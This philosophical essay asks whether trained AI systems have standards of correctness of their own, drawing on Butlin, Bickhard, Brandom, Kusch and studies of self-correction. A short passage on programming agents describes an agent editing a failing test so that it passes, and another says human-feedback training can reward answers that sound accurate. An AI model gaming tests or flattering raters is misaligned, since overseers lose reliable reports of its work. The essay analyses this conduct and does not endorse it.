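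He thinks the missing element is sensitivity to instrumental value, which an output has when it leads to better results later. His main example is a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games with the game score as its reward.

The mushroom-picking robot shows how a system can acquire this sensitivity. Suppose it can pick mushrooms at the roadside for a reward of 3, which ends the trip, or walk on to a wood for no immediate reward. Picking in the wood earns 10 and also ends the trip. The robot learns by temporal difference learning with a discount of 0.9. Its estimates of future reward all start at 0 and, for simplicity, each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. After the robot picks in the wood once, its estimate for picking there is 10. The next time it walks on from the roadside, its estimate for walking on becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10, or 9. This is more than the 3 for picking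 at the roadside, so the robot comes to walk past the roadside mushrooms because of where walking on leads.

AlexNet can't learn anything of this kind, because its answers don't affect its later inputs. Even if they did, the learning algorithm compares each output only with the label for the same input, so it wouldn't take that effect into account.

Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs lead to later inputs, and it must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. Neither learning nor instrumental behaviour is enough on its own. A robot programmed to take the shortest way through a particular maze is not an agent by this definition, because it behaves instrumentally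 without having learned to. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not an agent either, because its choices never change the situation it faces.

In his final section, Butlin restates the difference in terms of standards. Functions belong to features of a system, such as the weights that training has stabilised. Goals belong to whole systems, because the whole system interacts with its environment through a series of outputs. One can explain why the robot's weights exist by their effects, as with AlexNet. One can also explain why the robot walks past the roadside by what this contributes to its reward for the trip, which means attributing a goal to the robot. Every system with a goal has features with functions, but so do many systems without goals.

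The forager's network falls into the second group. It can perform its function well or badly, but it has no goal of identifying mushrooms. Butlin uses "goal" in a thin sense that doesn't require having the goal in mind. He says he has yet to test the proposal against animals, plants and other biological cases.

A goal doesn't make a system independent of its supervisors either, because engineers chose the robot's reward just as the forager chose his labels. The network's standard applies to one answer at a time, but the robot's applies to the whole trip, so a choice that earns the robot an immediate reward can still be a mistake.

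### Mimics and duplicates

Engineers could record what the robot does and use supervised training to make a second robot copy it. The examples would pair "at the roadside" with the label "walk on" and "in the wood" with the label "pick". The two robots would then behave identically. Butlin denies that such a mimic is an agent, because it learned to match labels and where walking on leads had no effect on its learning. The value of reaching the wood explains why the label was "walk on", so it contributes indirectly to the mimic's behaviour. Butlin replies that this value affected only the origin of the training data. Saying that the mimic walks on in order to reach the wood puts an interpretation on its labels.

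"Borrowed" describes the mimic better than it describes most trained systems. Matching its labels is the mimic's own function, but the purpose of walking on comes from the first robot. If the wood burned down and both continued training as before, the first robot would receive lower rewards and eventually stay at the roadside, while the mimic would keep walking until someone gave it new labels. If engineers stopped both from learning, no behavioural test could distinguish them, yet Butlin would call only the first an agent.

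He prefers this result to looking for the difference in what happens just before an output. Neither AlexNet nor the Atari player does much reasoning at that moment, so it is hard to tell them apart using an account of agency based on present causes. This argument will persuade only people who already think the two systems differ.

Accounts based on history also face a standard objection, in which a perfect replica of an adult human emerges from a swamp by chance. The replica walks and talks like anyone else, but it has never learned anything. Butlin accepts that this "swampman" would not be an agent at first. Many people find that hard to believe, since the swampman would seem to answer questions and look for food for the same reasons as anyone else.

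The corresponding verdict is easier to accept for a classifier. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as the forager's network, that network would output "edible" for the same photographs. But no feedback would have favoured that output, and it would be a coincidence that the first of its two numbers had anything to do with eating. If people started using it as a guide to mushrooms, it would be a bad guide by a standard that came from their use of it.

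Ordinary copies, by contrast, plausibly share the functions of the original. When a company installs trained weights on thousands of machines, the copies exist because training preserved those dispositions in the original, so they share its functions much as a young animal's heart shares the function of its parents' hearts. On the history view, the two single-weight systems from the second section also have different functions, because they were trained on different labels, even though they ended with the same weight. Anyone who thinks a standard should make some difference to what a system now does will see this as a drawback, and a later section covers Mark Bickhard's version of the objection.

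### What human feedback adds to a language model

Next-word training preserves dispositions in a language model because they give high probabilities to the words that people wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next token the model's "proximate" function. An output fails by that standard if it is a poor prediction, whether or not it is true. They contrast this function with "ultimate" functions, the broader ends that a model serves by predicting words, and ask whether any of these involve the world.

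They argue that training on human feedback can supply such a standard. Annotators usually rank answers by stated criteria, which often include honesty or truthfulness, so training favours some answers partly because they match reality. One function of a model trained this way is therefore to produce true statements, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one. It can have this function even if it rarely succeeds. Prey animals frequently mistake harmless things for predators, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, but the function of their alarm reactions is still to detect predators.

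On this argument, the kind of feedback a model receives matters more than the kind of input. The model CLIP learns to match images with captions, but Coelho Mollo and Millière find nothing in its training that would give it a function of this sort. A model that has processed only text can have one if people have rewarded it for accuracy.

Williams reaches a similar conclusion from Shea's account. Next-word training favours the most likely continuation of a text, whether it is true or false. Human raters can mark an answer down for being false or incoherent, and Williams argues that training then selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. He illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears of it at first. A model that has not been retrained still gives Warsaw as the capital. That answer remains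 correct if the model's function is to predict what people write, but it has become an error if the function includes getting the facts right, even though nothing inside the model has changed.

The distinction affects how researchers should score experiments. In a 2023 study, Chen and colleagues altered the internal activity of two language models so that it corresponded less well to a city's true coordinates. The models then became worse at naming the city's country. The researchers scored the answers against real geography. Williams objects that these models had been trained only to predict text, so the right measure was how probable each answer was as text.

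Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that human feedback can make so much difference. Without any specialised further training, GPT-3 performed better on a range of tasks than earlier models that had received it. This sort of performance leads people to ask whether a model's outputs mean anything, and Grindrod thinks it would be odd if a procedure as comparatively marginal as human feedback decided the answer. He agrees that prediction alone gives a model no function involving the world, since a model could presumably learn to predict a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing.

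A system's abilities and the standards it is judged by can have different sources. A guide dog gets its eyesight, legs and memory from evolution and its upbringing, but a comparatively short course of training gives it the job of stopping at kerbs. A dog that leads its owner into traffic has failed by the standard set in that training. Similarly, even if training on human feedback contributes little to a model's fluency, it may still determine which of the model's fluent answers are mistakes.

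Grindrod's own proposal starts from Millikan's account of words. People keep using a word or a grammatical form because it does something useful for both speaker and hearer. The function of statements, for instance, is to produce true beliefs in hearers. A particular sentence inherits its function from this history of use, whatever the speaker's state of mind. An ant's trail that happens to spell a sentence has no such function, because its shape has nothing to do with why people use those words. Grindrod suggests that a language model's outputs do inherit these functions, because training has made the model sensitive to the reasons why words recur where they do. If so, a false statement from the model fails by a standard that belongs to the sentence, even if the model's function is only to predict. This plausibly explains how outputs can be false, but it doesn't give the model itself a standard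 of accuracy.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that prediction itself can lead to functions that involve the world, because keeping track of the world may be a good way to lower the loss. A model would predict the words of a physics textbook better if it had some internal grasp of physics. Their best example is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the rules or a board. A separate small network could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers altered that activity to correspond to a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board.

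This looks like the kind of learning that Dretske described. Training connected an internal state to an output partly because the state correlated with the board position. The state then has the function of tracking the board, even though the model as a whole has the function of predicting the next move in the list.

Part of a model can be answerable to the facts even when the whole model is not. Williams describes a model that continues a text by someone with poor knowledge of geography. The model might use an internal state that tracks a country's real capital, then name a different city because the writer would probably have got it wrong. The internal state would be accurate and the output would be a good prediction, but the sentence would be false. Disagreement about whether "the model" has a standard of truth may partly come from treating these three assessments as one.

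Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that a few solved examples in a prompt can give a model a function while it processes that prompt. They cite evidence that the examples affect its outputs in a similar way to gradient descent. The case for a function is weaker here because the examples come before the model's answer and the weights don't change, so no feedback on the model's own outputs explains why any disposition persists.

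It is less clear whether human feedback gives a model goals as well as functions. Butlin denies that models trained only on prediction are agents, because their outputs never affected later inputs during training. In use, each word they produce becomes part of the next input, but they couldn't have learned to exploit this. During human feedback training, an early word can lead to later words that complete a highly rated answer, and the rating can reinforce the early word for that reason. That seems to satisfy Butlin's conditions if each word is an output. If the whole answer is a single output, the model is more like the system choosing among slot machines. Butlin takes that view of translation systems that compare complete sentences before producing one. A model rewarded for finishing a conversation or a long task, where each answer affects the next input, would satisfy his conditions whether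 the output is a word or a whole answer.

### Matching the labels or getting the facts right

Even when everyone agrees on what happened in the past, it may be unclear which function that history supports. Frogs snap their tongues at small black flying things. In Shea's view, as Williams reports it, snapping persisted because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious, so a frog that catches some other small black thing has failed. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Karen Neander's account of similar behaviour in toads, in which the toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving. By that standard, a toad that reacts to an inedible moving speck may have seen it correctly. The two accounts partly concern different things, an action and a perception, but they show that the question of what selection kept a trait for can have more than one answer.

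The rule-following problem suggests that there are countless other candidate functions. Every fly that frogs ever ate also fits the description "nutritious or born after 2100". History rules out more candidates than a list of cases does, because a property can fit every case without explaining anything. Frogs survived because flies fed them, and "or born after 2100" adds nothing to that explanation. This excludes the strangest functions, but not always the ones people seriously disagree about.

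The serious candidates for the network's standard are matching the forager's labels and getting the facts right. We can compare them by asking which one explains why training kept the network's dispositions. As the first section explained, the facts about the mushrooms could affect the weights only through the labels. They may well have done so for 970 of the photographs, because the forager typed the right word and presumably knew something about those species. They did not do so for the other 30, which showed poisonous mushrooms that the network came to call "edible" only because he had.

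On the history view, the network performs its function when it calls a new photograph of the poisonous species edible, because its function is to match the labels. Matching the labels explains what the network learned from all 1,000 photographs, while getting the facts right explains at most 970. One could object that the 30 mislabeled photographs are noise around a function that the other 970 established, just as a frog's function is to catch food although it sometimes catches dirt. But dirt never fed a frog, whereas answering "edible" lowered the network's loss on each of the 30 photographs. The answer is still false and could kill someone, but to say that the network was supposed to get it right, one has to appeal to a standard that people bring to it, either what the forager was trying to record or what people want the network for.

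This function extends to unlabelled photographs because training stabilised a disposition to answer "edible" when a photograph shows certain features. If a new photograph shows those features too, the network does what training kept that disposition for. If the photograph shows a species unlike any in the training set, there may be no fact about which answer the network's history supports.

The same difficulty affects systems that make decisions about people. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank that refuses Lucie a mortgage because a network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases to reproduce the scores of human credit assessors. The bank tells Lucie that the number represents her creditworthiness. Judging by its training, the network's function is to give the score that an assessor would have given.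 If the assessors habitually marked down people from her district, the network performs that function by marking her down too, even if she would have repaid the loan in full. Training on repayment records would have given it a function closer to what the bank claims, at least for people who received loans.

Human feedback training is often in the same position as SmartCredit. If raters believe the capital of Australia is Sydney, they will prefer that answer to "Canberra", and training will favour it. As long as their beliefs stay the same, it makes no difference which city is really the capital. Coelho Mollo and Millière, and Williams, are right about cases in which raters know or check the answer, because the facts then help to explain the rating. Where raters can't tell, training preserves whatever they find convincing. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the aim of this stage as getting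 models to "tell people what they want to hear", although they think models may come to represent the world on the way. So a single model could have the function of being accurate about capital cities, which raters can look up, but only the function of sounding accurate about questions beyond their expertise.

Feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion can avoid supervisors' mistakes. If the mushroom-picking robot were rewarded according to the diners' health the next morning, it might learn to avoid a species because people fell ill. The poison would then explain why the robot avoids the species, even if every expert believed it was safe. But a poison that damages the liver over several weeks wouldn't affect the next morning's reward. The robot would learn to pick a species containing that poison, and it would be right to do so by the standard its training supports, because its function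 would be to keep the diners well until the morning.

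## Whether a system must be able to detect its own errors

On the history view, a system can fail by its own standard without detecting the failure. A diseased heart malfunctions even though it can't detect that it pumps too little blood. Mark Bickhard, who works in philosophy and psychology, thinks representing the world requires more, because a system has representations of its own only if it can sometimes discover that they are wrong. If he is right, a network that can't discover its mistakes has no standard of accuracy of its own, whatever its history.

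### Bickhard's argument

Philosophers generally agree that an internal state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, also requires that the system itself be able to detect the error. Suppose a state in a machine usually occurs when a cow is present, but also occurs when a horse is nearby on a dark night. An observer who knows about both the state and the horse can call this a mistake. But if nothing in the machine could ever detect the mistake, Bickhard argues, the state is right or wrong only for the observer, so the machine has no representation of its own.

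An error is detectable in this sense if information about it is available inside the system and can affect what the system does next. Bickhard and Campbell (1996), in *Topologies of Learning and Development*, add that the system needn't be aware of it. Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, requires only that the system detect errors "however fallibly and occasionally".

Without any detection, he argues, a system can't use errors to guide its behaviour or to learn. Bickhard and Campbell set out the point about learning in steps:

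1. Learning requires a change inside the system.
2. A change is appropriate only when something has gone wrong, because changing a system that works may make it worse.
3. A system can't determine entirely from within that something has gone wrong. If it could, it would already have the information it was supposed to learn.
4. It must therefore produce some output and receive a response that reveals the error.

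A purely passive system, which receives inputs but produces no outputs, can't detect its own errors because none of its inputs is a response to anything it did. Bickhard and Campbell accept that such a system may change, for example by adjusting to how often different inputs occur. But its designer must have settled beforehand how it changes in response to each input, so they conclude that it only selects among alternatives designed in advance.

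The demand that a system be able to detect its own errors challenges the history view. A frog that snaps at a pebble can't compare the pebble with whatever selection favoured in its ancestors, although a biologist can. Bickhard also objects that functions from history make no difference to what a system does. Like the swampman, his example comes into existence by chance, but it is a lion, identical molecule for molecule to one in a zoo. Its heart would pump as well as the zoo lion's, but on the history view that heart would have no function.

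Bickhard argues that a system can detect its own errors by comparing an expectation with what happens inside it. This is his reply to the objection that no system could pass his test, because checking a belief against the world would require access to the world that didn't depend on one's beliefs, and sceptics have long pointed out that nobody has such access. When a frog sees a fly, its brain indicates that it could flick its tongue and enter the internal state that normally follows eating. (It needs such indications because it may have other options, like jumping into the water if a hawk's shadow appears.) If the frog flicks its tongue at a pebble instead and doesn't enter that state, the expectation was wrong. The frog can detect this from its internal state, without examining the pebble.

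This explains how an animal could detect some errors from within its own mind, but it covers only errors that violate an expectation. A forager who eats a mushroom that damages the liver over several weeks notices nothing wrong when he eats it. His belief that the mushroom is safe is already false, so what makes a particular belief false can't be his detecting the error. Bickhard can accept this, because on his account an expectation is false if the surroundings lack whatever would fulfil it. The demand for error detection is therefore more plausible as a claim about a system's general abilities than about each of its errors.

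### Norms from staying in existence

Bickhard still needs a source of standards that doesn't lie in the past, and he begins with a candle flame. The flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, draws in fresh oxygen and melts more wax. In his terms, each of these effects serves a function for the flame because it helps keep the flame going. The flame can't do anything else if the wax runs out, but a bacterium can adjust what it does to stay alive. It keeps swimming straight while the sugar around it is increasing and tumbles into a new direction when the sugar is decreasing.

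On this view, a heart has the function of pumping because the other organs depend on circulating blood. They still depend on it when the heart is diseased, which is why a diseased heart counts as defective. The organs of the newly formed lion depend on it too.

A trained network does badly by this test. Bickhard contrasts flames with atoms, which persist without upkeep. A file of weights is more like an atom, since it could be stored unused for years. The computer that runs the network needs electricity, but people supply it, much as pumps might supply chemicals to a vat in another of Bickhard's examples. A network's good answers may help to preserve it, because owners delete bad networks, but that doesn't seem to be enough to pass the test. Owners also throw away blunt saws, and hardly anyone would say that a saw cuts in order to stay in existence.

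The theory also has trouble with standards that have little to do with survival. Papineau's elderly man falsely believes that he is unlikely to develop cancer, and he may live just as long and be happier for it. A witness may tell the truth in court at the risk of her life. Bickhard sketches how a system could come to represent an abstraction such as a number. If one part of the system always tries a method three times before giving up, a second part that monitors the first could come to represent "three". This suggests how a self-maintaining system might develop arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why the witness should hold herself to the truth instead of to whatever keeps her safe.

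### Instituting norms and following them

Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, use self-maintenance to distinguish organisms from machines. A coffee machine's norms come from its designers or users, whereas an organism's norms come from what it must do to stay alive. Barandiaran and Egbert trace this approach to Aristotle and especially to Immanuel Kant, who described living things as self-organising. They credit Georges Canguilhem, a twentieth-century philosopher of medicine, with the distinction between establishing norms and merely following them.

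They illustrate it with a simulated cell. The cell consists of chemicals with concentration [A], which make more of themselves from food with concentration [F] and also decay. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, [A] changes at the rate

−0.075[A]³ + 0.5[F][A]² − [A].

The first term is the growth reaction running in reverse, the second is growth, and the third is decay. When [F] is 1.4 and [A] is 2, the rate is −0.6 + 2.8 − 2, or 0.2, so the cell grows. If [A] is only 1.5, the rate is about −0.18, and the cell will die unless its surroundings change. Moving to a place where [F] is 1.8 would raise the rate to about 0.27 and save it. In that sense the cell ought to move towards more food, and this "ought" comes from its own chemistry, not from anyone's plans for it.

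Barandiaran and Egbert say that a cell follows its norm when its movements tend to bring about the change it needs. A cell can follow its norm and still die. In one simulation, a cell was heading towards food but couldn't get enough of it in time, while another survived despite twice moving the wrong way.

Instituting a norm is different from detecting a failure to meet it. The cell steers by changes in [F] and not by [A], so it doesn't register that it is dying. Barandiaran and Egbert accept that a system can follow its norm "blindly" in this way, and suggest that full agency may require a closer connection between instituting a norm and following it. They also point out that a norm has no causal effect on the cell, because it is a fact about what would happen under various conditions. This weakens Bickhard's complaint that functions based on history make no difference to what a system does.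 He can still say that two identical cells in identical surroundings must have the same norm, whereas two identical lions can have different functions if their histories differ.

*Pregnant Agencies*, a paper on interactions between mother and fetus, counts any system whose norms come from outside as heteronomous, or governed by something else. A fetus can't live without another body, yet what is good or bad for it plausibly follows from its own organisation. So depending on someone else for survival needn't mean getting one's norms from them.

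### A classifier with and without its training apparatus

After training the forager's network, engineers can freeze its weights. If it then outputs "edible" and someone falls ill, the network doesn't change, and it will give the same answer to the same photograph again. A low probability, such as 0.55 for "edible", doesn't amount to detecting an error either, because it may indicate that the photograph is hard to classify but doesn't show that the answer was wrong.

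Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, apply Bickhard's criterion to networks of this kind. They consider one that has learned to classify faces by age using wrinkles. Given a young face with painted wrinkles, it outputs "old". They argue that it has made no mistake from its own perspective, since it responded to wrinkles and the wrinkles were there. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake, by contrast, expects it to be able to move and bite, and can find out that it can't.

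Their objection doesn't apply to every possible network. They also simulated a small circuit with units for "salt" and "sugar", each connected to a set of expectations, such as that salt looks white and tastes salty. If something white activates the "salt" unit but then doesn't taste salty, error units switch on and suppress "salt". The circuit meets at least part of Bickhard's demand, although the researchers chose its expectations.

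The forager's network had something comparable during training, when the loss calculation checked each output against its label. Bickhard and Campbell discuss a similar arrangement, in which one part of a system makes attempts and another checks them. They don't consider the first part passive, because it sends its attempts to the second. But they say such learning is limited to the error criteria the system already contains.

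That limit is severe in the forager's case. If the network outputs "poisonous" for one of his 30 mislabelled photographs, training starts to replace a true answer with a false one. The network and its training apparatus can together detect a mismatch with the labels, but not a mistake about mushrooms. However, "designed in advance" poorly describes the rest of what the network learns, because nobody chose the features of cap and stem that it relies on. Its architecture limits what it can learn, but an animal's brain structure presumably does too.

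Whether the network detects its own errors therefore depends on what we count as part of the system. The weights alone detect nothing, but together with the loss and the file of labels they detect mismatches. If we also include the forager, the system can discover that a label is wrong whenever he does. But then the labels no longer come from outside, and premise 3 of the argument that learned standards are borrowed is false. We can define the system broadly or narrowly, but we can't include the labels to claim that it detects its own errors and then exclude them to claim that its standard comes from elsewhere.

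Animals raise the same question, since pain is a signal from one part of the body to another. We count the detection as the animal's own, partly because the animal maintains itself, with parts that stay together and keep one another alive. The parts of a training set-up don't depend on one another in this way. Engineers remove the loss calculation when training ends, and the weights work just as well without it. This is a good reason to treat the frozen network as the system people use, and to say that it can't detect its errors even though its training involved detecting them.

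### Recommenders and the practices they change

Engineers periodically retrain some systems, such as video and film recommenders, on how users responded to their suggestions. If a recommender predicted that a user would watch a film and she didn't, retraining lowers similar predictions. Such a system comes much closer to Bickhard and Campbell's requirement than a frozen classifier does, because the users' behaviour is a response to its own output.

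Grosman and Reigeluth go further. They argue that recommenders, unlike the surveillance system for nuclear sites, help to institute norms, because a recommender's suggestions affect what people watch and the system later learns from what they watch.

Suppose viewers are equally willing to watch either of two films, but by chance the first few watch film A six times and film B four times. A recommender that always offers the more popular film will offer A to the next 100 viewers. If half of them accept, the totals become 56 and 4. The recommender's own choices have made viewers appear to clearly prefer A in the new training data. Real recommenders try to include some variety, which would weaken this effect.

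Grosman and Reigeluth distinguish error, which someone can correct using an existing norm, from "errancy", which is unexpected behaviour that may start a different norm. They consider recommending closer to errancy, and ask what it would mean for a recommendation to be false. In their view, the norms belong to a shared activity in which tastes develop and both the recommender and its users take part.

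A recommender can change a practice without setting a standard. If enough people cut across a lawn, they wear a path that others follow, but they don't make it correct to walk there. If nothing could count as a false recommendation, that would be a reason to doubt that any standard applied, not evidence that the recommender had created one. Recommendations can in fact fail in several ways. For example, a user may ignore the film, or watch it and regret the evening. The engineers' measure of success determines which of these failures training corrects, and the loop doesn't change that measure. In the example, the system comes to favour film A only because the engineers have made popularity the test.

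Grosman and Reigeluth could reply that people also institute many norms gradually and unintentionally, as when slang spreads. They say that unexpected behaviour can help to institute a norm if it receives attention and comes to have value, which seems right. If a music service kept recommending two-minute songs until musicians wrote shorter ones and listeners complained that anything longer dragged on, a new standard would exist, and the recommender would have helped to cause it. But a record format that held only two minutes of music could have the same effect, and in both cases it is the listeners who treat long songs as too long. Some of the recommender's apparent contribution may also come from other people. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* cautions that much apparent machine agency results from human work that has become invisible, including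 the work of programmers and of those who prepare training data.

### Checking an answer with and without outside feedback

A programming agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and act on the results, gets more direct evidence of its errors. It writes code, runs tests, reads which ones failed and tries again. Its errors guide its behaviour even if the model's weights stay frozen, because the test results become part of its input and affect what it writes next. The effect lasts only as long as the results remain in the input, unless someone later uses them for training.

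An agent could also edit a failing test until it passed, which would hide the error without fixing it. An agent that used tests as evidence of whether its program worked would have a reason not to do this, but an agent that aimed only to make the tests pass would not. So an agent's ability to detect failed tests does not show which standard it is trying to meet.

Bickhard's demand that a system be able to detect its own errors also leaves open whose standard the system is applying. The examiner who marks essays by her board's scheme may notice that she has given one essay too many marks. She has detected her own error, but the scheme is still the board's. Detecting one's own errors may therefore be necessary for holding a standard as one's own, but it isn't sufficient.

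A language model can also review its answer without running any tests. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) describes the usual experiment, in which one model produces an answer, criticises it and revises it, with no tools, correct answers or human feedback. The restriction matters because an improvement after outside feedback doesn't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. For example, if researchers ask for a revision only when the first answer is wrong, they have already detected the error for the model.

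*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 openly available models on yes-or-no questions, school mathematics problems and questions about inferring causes from correlations, and recorded how often a revision corrected a wrong answer and how often it made a right answer wrong. On the mathematics problems, revision raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, by 25.5 percentage points, but it also turned 19.1 percent of the model's initially correct answers into wrong ones.

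The gain is large, but it isn't clear evidence of error detection. Suppose a model ignored its first answers, solved every problem afresh, and got 80.9 percent right on the second attempt whether or not the first was right. It would then get wrong 19.1 percent of the problems it had first answered correctly. If it had started at 55.4 percent, it would also gain 25.5 points without detecting any errors. The second attempt might be better simply because the model does more working. Llama-3.1-8B may have revised its answers more selectively than this, but these two figures can't establish that. Better evidence would be a model keeping its correct answers more often than a fresh attempt would have reproduced them.

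Zhang also compared three policies: always keeping the first answer, always accepting the revision, and using signals available after the first answer to decide whether to request a revision. The selective policy helped in some settings, which suggests that the signals carried some information about whether revision was worthwhile, but in others a simpler policy did better. In a separate test on the yes-or-no questions, the wording of the request changed the balance between wrong answers corrected and right answers spoiled, so a model's readiness to find fault with its answer depends partly on how it is asked.

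Any review of this kind is also limited in what it can find. A model may catch a slip in multiplication because a second method gives a different result. But if every text it learned from calls a poisonous species edible, rereading its answer won't give it any reason to doubt that answer.

### Infants and pupils

People, too, often rely on others to find their errors. A pupil who has misunderstood how to carry will get sum after sum wrong until a teacher marks them. An infant who calls every animal "dog" can't look the word up and needs someone else to correct the mistake. If people had to find their errors unaided to have standards of their own, most would have none in anything they were still learning.

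Bickhard's demand doesn't have this consequence. Bickhard and Campbell require that the sign of an error come from outside whatever part of the system made it, and a teacher's red cross can be such a sign. Infants also detect some errors without a teacher. When an infant reaches for a cup and closes her hand on nothing, her expectation fails. If she asks for the dog and her father brings the cat, she may learn something from his response even if he didn't mean to correct her.

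A sign of error matters only if the learner can use it. A frozen classifier cannot receive one. A classifier in training receives one for every wrong answer but cannot check whether the sign is itself mistaken. The pupil can redo her sum on her fingers and find that the teacher marked it wrongly. She can do this only because she has some grasp of addition apart from the teacher's marks, though she probably got most of that from other people too.

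## How a community holds its members to a standard

The pupil can catch her teacher's mistake only if what someone takes to be right can differ from what is right. Many philosophers think this difference exists only where people correct one another. They explain norms by social normativity, the practice in which people treat what others say and do as correct or incorrect.

### When whatever seems right is right

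Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. He can't explain the sign to anyone else because only he has the sensation. When he writes "S" again a week later, his only evidence that the sensation is the same is that it seems the same to him. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes Wittgenstein's comment that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", from which Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here. Similarly, a darts player who drew the target around wherever her dart landed would never miss, because she wasn't aiming at anything.

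Nobody else can observe the man's sensation, and commentators disagree about whether the point also applies to things others can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes a "community view", which holds that language must actually be shared, not merely shareable. On that view, the man's problem is that nobody can correct him, so someone who counted sheep entirely alone would have the same problem.

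### Kripke's answer to the sceptic

Kripke reads Wittgenstein this way and uses the community to answer the sceptic, who asked what makes it true that a woman means plus by "+" and not quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that he first concedes that no fact about her makes it true. He then asks instead when people may assert "she means addition" and what use the assertion has.

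People may say that someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. In Kripke's example, a customer hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer recites the numerals up to five, handing over an apple at each. This kind of trade depends on people counting alike, so it is useful to know whose counting one can rely on. If the customer starts giving bizarre answers to simple sums, the grocer is no longer justified in saying that she means addition by "plus".

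If we consider a person in isolation, the only ground for saying that he ought to answer 125 is that he feels inclined to, so he can't be inclined to say 125 when he should say 5. In a community, other people's inclinations give them grounds for saying that he is wrong, however confident he feels.

The other members of the community have no deeper justification for their answers than the person they are judging. They too apply the rule "blindly", in Kripke's word, and their agreement is a brute fact. If they explained it by saying that they all mean plus, the sceptic could ask what makes that true. Kripke also denies that 68 and 57 add up to 125 merely because nearly everyone would give that answer. His account concerns when people may say that someone is adding, and it doesn't define addition.

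### Brandom's scorekeepers

Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives a fuller account of what people do when they hold one another to norms. He starts from the fact that people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. If applying a rule correctly always required a further rule, nobody could ever apply one, so some norms must exist in what people do before anyone states them.

A standard requires more than regular behavior. When everyone in a village walks on the shady side of the street, a norm exists only if they treat walking in the sun as incorrect, for instance by telling visitors off. Brandom calls these reactions normative attitudes.

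In conversation, people treat one another as having commitments and entitlements. Suppose Ben shows Ana a mushroom and says it is a chanterelle. He has also committed himself to claims he didn't state, including that it is a fungus and that it is safe to eat. If he examined the gills, he may also be entitled to his claim, and Ana can repeat it on his authority. If he guessed, he is committed to the claim but not entitled to it.

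Ana keeps track of all this, which Brandom compares to keeping score in a game. When Ben adds that the mushroom grew on a dead stump, she changes his score, because chanterelles grow in soil and his two claims conflict. Ben keeps score on her as well. The game needs at least two players, and the scores they keep can differ because there is no official scoreboard.

Brandom uses the difference between scores to answer the worry that people can't be wrong about norms if those norms come from their attitudes. Suppose Ana recognises the mushroom as a jack-o'-lantern, a poisonous species. She can report Ben's belief in his terms, by saying he believes that it is an edible chanterelle, or in hers, by saying he believes of a jack-o'-lantern that it is good to eat. The second kind of report, called a *de re* ascription, separates what Ben takes to be correct from what Ana takes to be correct about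 the same object.

Ben can draw the same distinction about Ana, and either of them can draw it about everyone else put together. No one's attitude, even a majority's, automatically decides what is correct. Similarly, a promise binds people only because they treat promises as binding, yet someone can be mistaken about what she promised.

In his reply to Jürgen Habermas, *Facts norms and normative facts*, Brandom names two further parts of his account of objectivity. One is the distinction between commitment and entitlement, which lets Ana hold that Ben reached his claim responsibly even though it is false. The other is the role of perception and action, which can leave people with incompatible commitments. If Ben eats the mushroom and spends the night vomiting, he has reason to withdraw his claim even if Ana says nothing.

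Brandom compares commitments and entitlements to obligations and permissions, but Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this can't be right and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. Ben's case illustrates the difficulty. His claim commits him to the mushroom's not being a bicycle, but he is hardly obliged to say so or even to think about it. Kiryushchenko (2016) reports general agreement that Brandom's explanation of objectivity faces unresolved problems, and Brandom himself calls Habermas's scepticism about it understandable.

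### Kusch on norms without company

Martin Kusch, who defends Kripke's solution in *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006), makes the strongest claim about communities. In *Normativity and Community*, he argues that rules, conventions and standards of correctness can exist only within communities, so a socially isolated individual can't produce any of them.

He distinguishes following a rule from merely acting in accordance with it. On the escalators of the London Underground, people stand on the right and walk on the left. Many tourists who can't read the signs stand on the right anyway, but they aren't following the rule. To follow it, a person must know, on some level, what she is doing and what she is supposed to do.

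Kusch illustrates his main argument with a rule he shares with his wife, to go running in the morning. When they adopted it, they hadn't thought about hangovers, visiting relatives or early appointments. Each time they decide such a case, they partly determine what the rule requires. If he had the rule on his own, any excuse he accepted would be a good one. He can misapply it only because his wife may refuse to accept that a hangover counts. Sharing a rule about Sunday dinners with his family isn't enough, because correcting him about dinner doesn't settle what the running rule requires. He concludes that a person can follow a rule only while belonging to a group whose other members follow the same rule.

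This is convincing for vague rules, but less so for exact ones. Kusch considers someone who works on a Rubik's cube alone, sees a single colour on each visible face, then turns the cube round and finds a mixture on the back. Kusch replies that the solver is still deciding what counts as a solution, for instance whether it must take fewer than a hundred moves. But if the solver has already decided that each face must be a single colour, he can discover his mistake by looking at the back, without anyone else's help, even if he hasn't settled the number of moves.

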